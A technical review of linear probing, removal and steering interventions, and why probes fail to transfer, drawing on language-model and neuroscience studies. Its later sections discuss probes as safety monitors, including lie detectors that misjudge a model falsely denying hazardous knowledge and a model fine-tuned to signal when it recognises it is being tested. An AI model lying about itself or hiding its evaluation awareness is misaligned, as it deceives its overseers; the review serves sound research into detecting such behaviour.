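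Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues initialized the word vectors randomly instead, probe accuracy for the same type of network fell to about 61 percent. Their probes had a hidden layer, so the experiment tests whether the information is present more than whether it is linearly readable. But it does show that a network can retain a feature from its pretrained word vectors even when the feature is not useful for its task.

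### Two pictures behind one accurate probe

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, describe two very different layers that give the same probe result. In a "linear world model", the activations are mostly a linear copy of the variables behind the input, such as the positions of objects in a picture. In a "kernel machine", the layer computes many nonlinear functions of the input. With enough of these functions, a linear probe can read almost any smooth variable, even if the layer's weights are random, and most of the variance in the activations is unrelated to that variable.

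To distinguish the two, Kutluozen and colleagues also predict the activations from the variables. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' variance that a linear function of the variables can explain. Suppose a layer has two activations, one equal to a variable, with variance 1, and one unrelated to it, with variance 9. A probe reads the variable perfectly, so the forward R² is 1, but the reverse R² is only 0.1. The highest reverse R² that any single variable could reach in this layer is 0.9, the share of the variance that lies along the direction with the most variance, so this variable reaches a ninth of the maximum.

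They first tested this measure on simulated networks with two known variables. With about 100 hidden neurons, even an untrained network had a forward R² near 1. With 1,024 neurons, the reverse R² differed widely between networks that could not have been distinguished using a probe. It was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for one trained to report the variables, and 0.99 for one trained with a penalty on large weights.

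The main experiment used DINOv3-B/16, an image encoder trained on unlabeled pictures, and copies of it with random weights. Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 scenes in each of two drawing styles. Every scene had four people and two animals, and the probes predicted their 12 position coordinates.

| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| forward R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
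| reverse R² as a share of its ceiling, in one style | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| principal components that hold 90 percent of the variance the coordinates explain | 17 | 55 to 59 |
| correlation of predicted and true coordinates, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| the same correlation, for a probe fitted on the other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The pretrained encoder falls between the two cases. Training clearly added structure related to the coordinates, but most of the encoder's variance is unrelated to them. The forward R² understates what training added. With the probe's penalty tuned, the random encoder reached a forward R² of 0.66 and the pretrained encoder's was only about 1.4 times as high, whereas their reverse R² values differ by a factor of about ten.

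Higher probe accuracy doesn't mean that more of the layer is devoted to the variables. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, the forward R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. But the reverse R² has its own problems. On two standard sets of test images, the pretrained encoder had a higher forward R² than the random one but a lower reverse R². The random encoder's activations on these images varied along only a few directions, which brought the ceiling on its reverse R² close to 1.

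None of these measures tests whether the network uses what the probe reads. If a layer stores a million features in superposition, each accounts for a tiny share of the variance, but later layers may still depend on every one. Kutluozen and colleagues say that low scores rule out only a linear world model of the chosen variables. They expect interventions along directions from low-scoring layers to work on familiar inputs and fail more often on new combinations, but they leave testing this to future work.

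### Removing a direction

To find out whether later layers use a feature, researchers have to change the activations and observe what happens. The simplest intervention removes the probe's direction. If w is the probe vector scaled to length 1 and μ is the average activation vector, the network continues from

x′ = x − ((x − μ)·w) w

instead of x. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applies this formula to a direction that separates two languages. If the network then does much worse than after a comparable random change, it seems to have depended on that direction.

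In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned removal into a systematic test of whether a network uses a property. Because one linear probe may not capture everything readable about a property, they trained a probe, removed its directions, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. They did this to the final activations of the language model BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before removal, its accuracy was about 94 percent.

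| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
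| end of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers but not at the end. The result also depends on the task. When BERT predicted hidden words, as in training, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to establish much.

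The large drops are harder to interpret, because BERT has only 768 activations per token and the procedure sometimes removed nearly that many directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, the procedure this time removed 765 directions, and word prediction accuracy fell to 14.6 percent. Removing 765 random directions lowered it even further, to 4.9 percent, so the drop is not evidence that BERT uses part of speech.

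Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average and the average of the other classes. The second method, from *LEACE* (2023), provably removes everything a linear probe can read about a property. Word prediction accuracy fell to 65.4 percent with mean projection and 71.0 percent with LEACE, while removing 45 random directions hardly changed it. BERT appears to use part of speech, but removing it lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points instead of about 80. *LEACE* also reports that the effect is concentrated in layer 11, although probes read part of speech best in earlier layers.

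### Refitting the probe after removal

Many studies test whether a network needs a feature by removing only the probe's direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this test doesn't work. Suppose a network stores a feature y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the feature perfectly from the second copy. If the next layer reads the first copy, the network fails even though the information is still there. If it reads the second, performance doesn't change even though the network needs the feature. The size of the performance drop is therefore weak evidence unless a probe retrained after the removal can no longer read the feature.

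Removing the difference-of-means direction works better in this example because it points along (1, 1), so removing it deletes both copies. In general, once the two classes have the same average activations, no linear readout can predict a yes-or-no feature with a smaller squared error than a constant, although a threshold may still do better than chance. The failure therefore comes from removing the probe vector, which can differ from the directions along which the network stores the feature.

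Jiang trained five types of small network on three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an even or odd number of ones, the order of three objects as they are rearranged, and how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one probe direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 networks. On the first two tasks, the removal lowered the networks' performance by at most 4.9 percent, which could have been mistaken for evidence that they didn't need the feature.

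Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done. On those two tasks, nine of the ten combinations of task and network type now lost 78 to 98 percent of their above-chance accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4 percent. But the probed feature was the answer itself, and in most cases the probed layer was the last one before the output. The output layer is also a linear readout, so it will almost inevitably fail once linear probes do.

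The bracket task gives better evidence because probes could already read the bracket depth in the first of the transformer's four layers. Removing 32 directions there reduced the transformer's performance by 83 percent, compared with 4 percent for random directions. The removal was incomplete, though, because probes could still partly read the depth after 100 directions were removed.

Mamba is a recurrent alternative to the transformer. One of the four Mamba networks that learned to track odd and even turned out not to need a readable feature. After 23 directions were removed, a new probe performed at chance (51.4 percent), but the network still solved the task.

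Jiang's check matters for a similar experiment in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), which trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly. Probes could read both the nesting depth and the distance between brackets, but removing the directions for either had almost no effect. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

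The second result shows what the network relies on. The first would show that the network ignores depth and distance only if refitted probes could no longer read them. Sharma and colleagues also report that the removed directions help determine where the network directs its attention. Removing a few directions for distance did less damage than removing random ones. This may be because, as Jiang describes, a probe can find a direction along which the activations hardly vary, so removing it changes little.

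If a feature is removed from one token in a language model, the model may be able to work it out again from other tokens that hold the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid removing features.

Removing a direction that a probe reads can also have the opposite of the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a 160-million-parameter model that, at one stage of training, did worse than chance at choosing between names. A probe could read whether a name had appeared before from one direction, which made that direction a plausible cause of the errors. But removing it lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and removing four times as much lowered it to 0.230.

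### Swapping values between inputs

Researchers can replace a feature's value with one from another input instead of deleting the feature, then check whether the output changes accordingly, as Marks and Tegmark did with true and false statements. Researchers can copy all the activations at one place in the network or only their component along one direction.

Copying all the activations at a given point in a network shows whether the relevant information is there. Sharma and colleagues damaged bracket sequences, then restored the original activations at one point at a time. Restoring them before the second attention layer repaired none of the errors, and restoring them after it repaired all of them. This places the step that finds the matching bracket in that layer, but it doesn't show which features of the activations matter.

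Copying only one direction is more specific. According to *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), swapping changes the intended feature more completely and reliably than removal does, even when the two methods are otherwise almost identical. This may be because swapping gives the feature a value that occurs in real text, while removal can produce something that doesn't, such as a word with no part of speech. With every method compared, changing the intended feature more completely also does more damage to other features.

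A successful swap doesn't prove that the network normally uses the feature. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Jiang discusses, found that copying values along a direction can change the output by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, x′ = x + αw, to see whether the output moves toward the concept. Removal tests whether the network needs a direction on some set of inputs, while steering tests whether adding it is enough to produce an effect in a given context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that both methods can create activations that no real input would produce. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore recommends combining readout and steering, as a stricter test than either alone.

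The best probe vector is usually a poor choice for steering. The earlier network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), and the probe vector for "cat" is (1, −0.75). Adding enough of this probe vector to raise the "cat" reading by 1 also lowers the "happy" reading by 0.6, whereas adding (1, 0) raises the "cat" reading by 1 without changing the "happy" reading.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They constructed a series of directions from a probe vector adjusted for other variation in the data to the plain difference of means, and compared them at steering strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering worked best either at the best probing directions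 or closer to the difference of means.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a model given conflicting instructions. Steering with the direction that best separated the classes raised the measure of successful steering only from 0.132 to 0.156, while steering with the average of four separate probes raised it to 0.530.

Steering can fail for reasons that have little to do with the feature. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) split a direction's immediate effect into three factors: how strongly the output reacts to movement along the direction, how much room the context leaves for words related to the concept, and whether the movement favors those words. In four language models, the output was sensitive mainly to about 1 percent of the dimensions, and these varied with the context. So a steering failure in a few contexts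 is weak evidence that a model never uses a feature.

Readability and control are related, though. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that simple measures of how far apart two classes lie strongly predict how well steering with the difference between their means works. This correlation doesn't show that the model uses the separation.

### What a test of a conjunction would require

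These interventions can go wrong for conjunctions even in the three-neuron network, whose output ignores A AND B. The conjunction has its own representation vector, which is the part of the activations that the separate effects of A and B don't explain:

(2, 0, 0) − (1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 1) + (0, 0, 0) = (0, −1, −1)

The probe vector is (1, −1, −1)/2. The table shows what happens when an intervention uses one or the other.

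| Features present | Intervention | AND reading | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | remove the probe vector's direction (with μ = 0) | 1 to 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A only | move along the probe vector | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| A and B | subtract the representation vector | 1 to 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last intervention gives the right answer. The probe vector overlaps with the output weights, so moving activations along it also changes the output's readout of A. Using the difference of means doesn't solve this for AND, because every input with the conjunction also has A. Any edit that prevents every linear probe from detecting the conjunction must therefore also damage the linear readout of A.

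XOR is easier to test. If all four combinations are equally common, XOR is uncorrelated with both A and B. Its difference of means is then (0, 1/2, 1/2), which lies along the conjunction's representation vector. Removing this direction leaves the network's output unchanged, as it should.

A researcher could apply the same test to "Alice XOR not" by balancing the four kinds of statement, removing the difference of means, checking that a refitted probe fails, and comparing the removal's effect on the model's next-word probabilities with that of equally large random changes. Apparently no one has published such a test for an XOR or AND direction in a general language model.

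The small Othello model comes closest to showing that a network uses an XOR that a probe can read. "Mine" is the XOR of "black" and "white is to move", and editing a square's state changed the moves the model predicted. Unlike "Alice XOR not", though, "mine" is a feature the model needs to predict legal moves.

### When readability is enough

A monitor that flags toxic text or false statements needs only a reliable readout. Its most useful detections may be those that the model's output doesn't reveal. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message. The model may continue with a harmless word such as "removed" even though its activations clearly encode the toxicity.

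Palit and colleagues separated the internal features of the model Gemma-2-2B that contribute to a toxicity probe from those that contribute to the model's next-word prediction. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the predicted words. Removing those that mattered only to the next word changed every prediction and left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed a quarter of the predicted words. They looked only at the next word, so the toxicity signal might still influence later ones.

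Requiring a probe to read only what the model uses can make it a worse detector. Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the directions that most affect the output. The median steering score improved by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, but median detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. The discarded directions helped with detection even though they had little effect on what the model wrote. A monitor can use them as long as they still track the feature on the inputs it receives.

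## Why can an accurate probe fail on new kinds of input?

Many probes with near-perfect accuracy on held-out examples do badly on inputs that differ from their training examples in topic, format or purpose, and a monitor will eventually receive such inputs. The usual cause is a spurious correlation in the training data. For instance, China has many large cities, so in a carelessly built set of statements about cities, the word "China" could predict which statements are true. A probe trained on that set to detect truth would partly detect the word instead. Marks pointed out that readable XORs would give probes another way to fail, even when no simple feature in the training data correlates with the label.

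### A feature that never changes in training

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for positive sentiment, feature A, on movie reviews and then applies it to product reviews. Feature B, "this is a product review", is absent from every training example. Marks's argument then runs as follows:

1. The network has a readable direction for A XOR B as well as one for A.
2. While B is absent, A XOR B has the same value as A, so both fit every training label.
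3. The two directions are perpendicular, and the activations vary equally along them.
4. The probe therefore gives both directions equal weight.
5. When B is present, A XOR B is the opposite of A. The two contributions cancel, and the probe's accuracy falls to 50 percent.

Because the A and XOR directions both help, logistic regression uses a mixture of them. The probe can therefore be partly right on product reviews, whereas using only one direction would make it completely right or completely wrong.

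The conclusion is far too strong. Some feature always differs between training and use, so the argument implies that no probe should ever work on new data. Real probes often do work on new data, and they tend to get worse gradually as the data changes. Marks found readable XORs in every case he tried, and the second step is simple arithmetic, so the remaining step to doubt is the assumption that the XOR is as salient as the feature itself.

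### How strong the XOR has to be

Suppose feature A has the value +1 when present and −1 when absent, and the XOR of A and B is coded the same way. Suppose also that the activations contain s times the value of A along one direction and t times the value of the XOR along a perpendicular one. B is absent from all the training examples, so the two values are always equal and the activations cluster around (s, t) and (−s, −t). If the noise is the same in all directions, difference of means and logistic regression both give a probe vector proportional to (s, t). With (s, t) as the probe vector, a typical positive example has a score of s² + t².

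When B is present, the XOR changes sign. A positive example now lies at (s, −t), and its score is s² − t². The margin is therefore

(s² − t²)/(s² + t²)

times what it was in training. This is 0 if the XOR is as salient as A, and 0.6 if it is half as salient. The accuracies in the table assume noise with a standard deviation of s/2 in every direction.

| Size of the XOR, t | Margin relative to training | Accuracy with B absent | Accuracy with B present |
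|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| s/4 | 0.88 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| s/2 | 0.60 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 3s/4 | 0.28 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| s | 0 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 2s | −0.60 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

A stronger XOR makes the probe more accurate on data like its training data and less accurate on other data. A researcher who picks the layer with the best held-out accuracy may therefore pick one where the probe transfers poorly.

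Shah made a similar point in reply to Marks, without the formula. If A is more salient than the XOR, A's contribution still outweighs the XOR's after B changes, so the probe can still classify everything correctly, though with less confidence. Marks thought his argument would still partly hold. Both are right, because without noise the probe makes no errors as long as t is smaller than s, but with noise a smaller margin leads to more errors.

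An XOR can also be readable while doing little harm to ordinary probes. In an earlier example, the activations had a small extra term that appears only when both features are present. A term of size 0.1 was enough to read the XOR exactly, provided there was little noise along its direction. With this term, the direction that separates A from its absence rotates by less than six degrees, and a difference-of-means probe loses at most 1 percent of its margin. This could explain how Marks's XOR probes were near-perfect even though ordinary probes often transfer.

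Even an XOR that is less salient than A can make a probe fail if the XOR has low noise. Linear discriminant analysis divides each direction's weight by the noise variance along it, and logistic regression often behaves similarly. If the XOR is half as salient as A and its noise has half the standard deviation, their contributions cancel when B changes. A difference-of-means probe ignores the noise and would keep 60% of its margin.

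### The same calculation in a trained circuit

Newgas offers his toy networks as an explanation of why probes can still generalize when XORs are readable. Reading an XOR from these networks takes larger weights than reading a single feature, so a probe that penalizes large weights should favor the single feature. He adds that, for some proportions of positive weights, penalizing the weights' absolute values instead of their squares may make the probe favor the XOR.

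A squared penalty still produces a mixture, so it matters how much of the XOR gets in. We can calculate this for his four classes of neurons. Fit a difference-of-means probe for feature 1 on inputs where feature 2 is absent, and scale it to read 0 and 1 on them:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Probe's reading of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.35 |

When feature 2 is added, the XOR slightly reduces the gap between the probe's readings with and without feature 1, from 1 to 0.87. The more serious problem is that both readings rise, because many of the neurons that respond to feature 1 also respond to feature 2. An input without feature 1 now reads 0.48, barely below the threshold of 0.5, so a little noise would produce many false positives.

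This shift is ordinary interference, and choosing a new threshold corrects it. The shift adds the same amount to every score, so the order of the scores and the AUC on the new inputs stay the same. If the AUC falls to 0.5 or below, a new threshold won't help, because the direction no longer tends to score positive examples above negative ones.

### From "Alice" to "Bob", and from plain to negated

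Marks trained a probe for truth only on those of his city statements that began with "Alice:", and it worked well on those that began with "Bob:". But when he trained a probe on plain city statements, it did much worse on negated ones.

The salience calculation fits both results. The XOR of speaker and truth has no obvious use in a model, so its signal is probably weak. The XOR of "not" and truth indicates whether the claim without "not" is correct, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found it to be one of the two strongest truth-related signals in the layer they studied.

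The shares of variance that Poulis and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B allow a better test. If t² and s² are their layer-7 shares for this XOR and for general truth, the relative margin is (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38), or about −0.6, so a probe trained on plain statements should rank negated ones backwards. It did so in the early layers. The ranking should reverse at layer 12, where the shares were equal, and the probe did work on both kinds of statement in the middle layers. The backwards ranking is the failure Marks described. "Not" never occurs in the training statements, so it can't have correlated with their labels.

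Results from different models are harder to compare. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. The paper concludes that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But it probed each model at a single layer, and for Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. A different choice of layer could have changed the ranking. The training and test statements also covered the same facts, with opposite labels for a statement and its negation, so memorizing a fact would have lowered a probe's test accuracy.

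Even a little variation in a feature helps a good deal, though Marks worried that a researcher would have to vary every feature the model represents. In the table's case with t equal to s, if B is present in a tenth of the training examples, linear discriminant analysis classifies 90 percent of inputs with B correctly, up from 50 percent. It improves because the XOR varies within each class and so gets less weight. Difference of means improves only to 62 percent. If B is present in half the examples, independently of A, both methods give the XOR no weight.

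If the features vary independently of one another and each is present half the time, A is uncorrelated with every XOR of A with any number of other features, so there is no need to collect every combination.

*Social Priors* (2026) used this remedy for negation. It fitted a truth direction to four sets of 354 statements each, one plain and one negated set about cities, and the same for Spanish–English translations. The direction perfectly separated true from false among both plain and negated statements. On 200 other statements, the AUC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across 15 models, with a median of 0.96. The direction would still make a weaker monitor than one might expect from these scores, because at a threshold with 1 percent false positives, the median model's direction caught only half of the positives.

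### Measuring transfer directly

Neuroscientists have a standard test for this kind of transfer. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call it cross-condition generalization performance. A researcher trains a linear classifier for one variable on some combinations of the other variables and tests it on the rest. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) gives a procedure for k yes-or-no features, in which the researcher fits the classifier with the other k − 1 features fixed at one setting, then averages its performance over all 2^(k−1) − 1 other settings.

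Bernardi and colleagues also define a parallelism score, which measures how closely the directions that separate a variable's two values agree across conditions. In the example with s and t, the direction for A is (s, t) when B is absent and (s, −t) when B is present. The cosine of the angle between them is (s² − t²)/(s² + t²), which equals the relative margin derived above. A researcher with a few labeled examples of each combination of A and B can therefore compare two differences of means to estimate how much a change in B will hurt a probe.

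If the four combinations of A and B form a perfect square, probes for A and B transfer perfectly, but a linear probe can't read their XOR. Pushing the corners out of the plane makes the XOR readable. In simulations by Bernardi and colleagues, probes for A and B still transferred well over a surprisingly wide range of such distortions. This corresponds to the rows of the table where t is well below s. If every combination has its own random pattern, a probe trained on all of them can read any feature, but one trained on only some does no better than chance on the rest.

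In the brain recordings, classifiers with similar accuracy differed in how well they transferred to new conditions. Two monkeys had learned to respond to four images under two sets of rules, which the experimenters switched without warning. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, a classifier identified which rules were in force with an accuracy of about 0.9, but cross-condition performance was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, before the response to the image began, accuracy was also about 0.9, but cross-condition performance was about 0.8.

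The test can also show which features a network was trained to classify. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and a linear classifier could read all of them from the last hidden layer. Only the two trained divisions had cross-condition performance significantly above chance.

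*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) reports a classifier that scored 0.26, well below chance, when it was trained on activity related to chosen prey and tested on unchosen prey. The feature was still readable, but its direction had partly reversed, as happens in the table when t exceeds s.

The geometry of recorded neural activity can also predict how well a classifier transfers to new conditions. *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (2022) derives a classifier's expected error in a new condition from the distances between average activity patterns and the size of the noise. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (2023) splits the neural code into linear and nonlinear parts and predicts how well a value classifier trained on options shown on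 the left works on options shown on the right. The predictions closely matched the performance of classifiers trained on the recordings.

Transfer can improve with learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* found that, early in learning, macaque neurons that distinguished two contexts with one pair of colors did not do so with another pair (r = −0.15). By the end of learning they did (r = 0.37), and a classifier trained on one pair worked on the other.

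*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result in Llama and Qwen models, using a text version of the monkeys' task with nonsense words. In some sessions, the model made a single error after the rules changed, then answered correctly for words it had not yet seen under the new rules, which showed that it had inferred the change. In those sessions, the middle-to-higher layers represented the current rules in a form that transferred better. Fine-tuning on task sequences raised the parallelism score by about 33 percent and cross-condition performance by about 13 percent. When Zeng and Wang instead trained the higher layers toward this geometry, sessions with inference became 2.7 times as common. This intervention is better evidence that the geometry affects the model's behavior than a readout alone could give.

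### Recent probes that don't transfer

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on company emails with one to ten examples of spam. Using 1,750 legitimate emails, instead of matching the number of spam emails, raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average and the share of spam they caught at a 1 percent false positive rate by 0.093. On an honesty benchmark, extra negative examples raised the AUC by 0.055. But when the spam probes were applied to text messages, the gain in AUC shrank to 0.012 and the share of spam caught fell by 0.031.

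The extra emails presumably helped the probes learn how one company's emails vary, which helps little with text messages. "This is an email" was constant in training, so an XOR with it may have contributed to the probes' failure on texts. Words or habits that mark spam in emails but not in texts may also have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The lie detectors that Moustafa and colleagues tested on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B failed more severely. When the model lied about itself, for instance by claiming to be human, a logistic regression probe had an AUC of 0.76 at an early layer and 0.84 at a later one. When the model falsely denied knowing how to carry out a hazardous task, the AUC fell to 0.14 and 0.13. A probe trained on this second dataset, using the activations after a follow-up question, could still detect the lies, with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.95.

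Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial under safety pressure in the opposite way to a plain fabrication. In terms of the XOR argument, this would require "this is a lie" XOR "the request is harmful" to be more salient than "this is a lie". A simpler explanation is that the probe partly measures how forthcoming an answer is. In this dataset, the cautious reply is the lie, and the model has to admit to dangerous knowledge to be honest, so a probe that associates caution with honesty would rate the lie as more honest. Of the types of lie they tried as training data, omissions worked best on the false denials at both layers, which favors this explanation because an omission also withholds information. Training on a mixture of omissions, fabrications and exaggerations was not the best choice for any of the four test sets.

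In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) traced a probe's misleading success to a single word. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognized that someone was testing it, which gave them a label for every prompt. They then tried to predict the symbol with probes fitted on the original model. The table gives the probes' AUC just before the model began reasoning.

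| Test set | Probe from prompts that announce a test or real use | Probe from reasoning that mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| WildChat, real user conversations | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |

On BBH, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. A probe could therefore do well just by distinguishing the two words. At the start of the reasoning, the probe that had scored an AUC of 0.931 scored only 0.427.

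This probe may have done no better than chance elsewhere because Donnelly and colleagues tested it on a different feature from the one it had learned to detect. Its training prompts included explicit statements of whether the user was an evaluator, while the fine-tuned model mostly responded to the format of test questions. This explanation doesn't require an XOR or a spurious correlation in training.

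Success on new topics can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on others, such as science. The AUC was 1.0 for every pair of subjects. But all the lies came from prompts that proposed a fiction game, and all the honest answers came from short, direct questions, so the probe could have achieved this score by detecting the game.

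### Telling an XOR from an ordinary correlation

Shah doubted that XORs cause a new kind of failure. He pointed to agents trained in a simple game where monsters are nearly always present. These agents keep collecting shields even when there are no monsters. Marks replied that this was an ordinary correlation, because collecting shields was correlated with high scores in training. He expected the agents to stop collecting shields if the designers had removed that correlation and kept the monsters. He conceded that his own case can also be described as a correlation, between A and A XOR B. In practice the two cases differ because a researcher can look for suspicious words or formats that predict the label, but has no such warning about a feature that never changes.

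Readable XORs also give a probe more features that can correlate with the label in training. In Marks's example, a movie review is followed by a statement that its sentiment is positive or negative, and the probe has to tell whether the statement is correct. The XOR of "the review contains 'awesome'" and "the statement says 'positive'" is a good guide to the answer, so a probe could use it even if the model has not judged whether the statement is true. Varying the two features more would not remove the problem, because both already vary in training.

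A researcher can tell the two causes apart by changing the training data in two separate ways. For the lie detectors, the first test would add harmful requests while preserving the link between caution and honesty. If an XOR with harmfulness caused the reversal, this should restore the probe's accuracy. The second test would balance cautious and forthcoming answers among both lies and truths, without adding harmful requests. This should help only if the probe had been detecting caution.

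Most repairs to the training data both vary features that had been constant and break accidental correlations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on one kind of lying in Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of about 0.28 on five other types of truth, while a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. A general direction therefore existed, but the narrow training data wasn't enough to identify it. Because the combined data made both changes, the improvement doesn't show which problem caused the original probe to fail.
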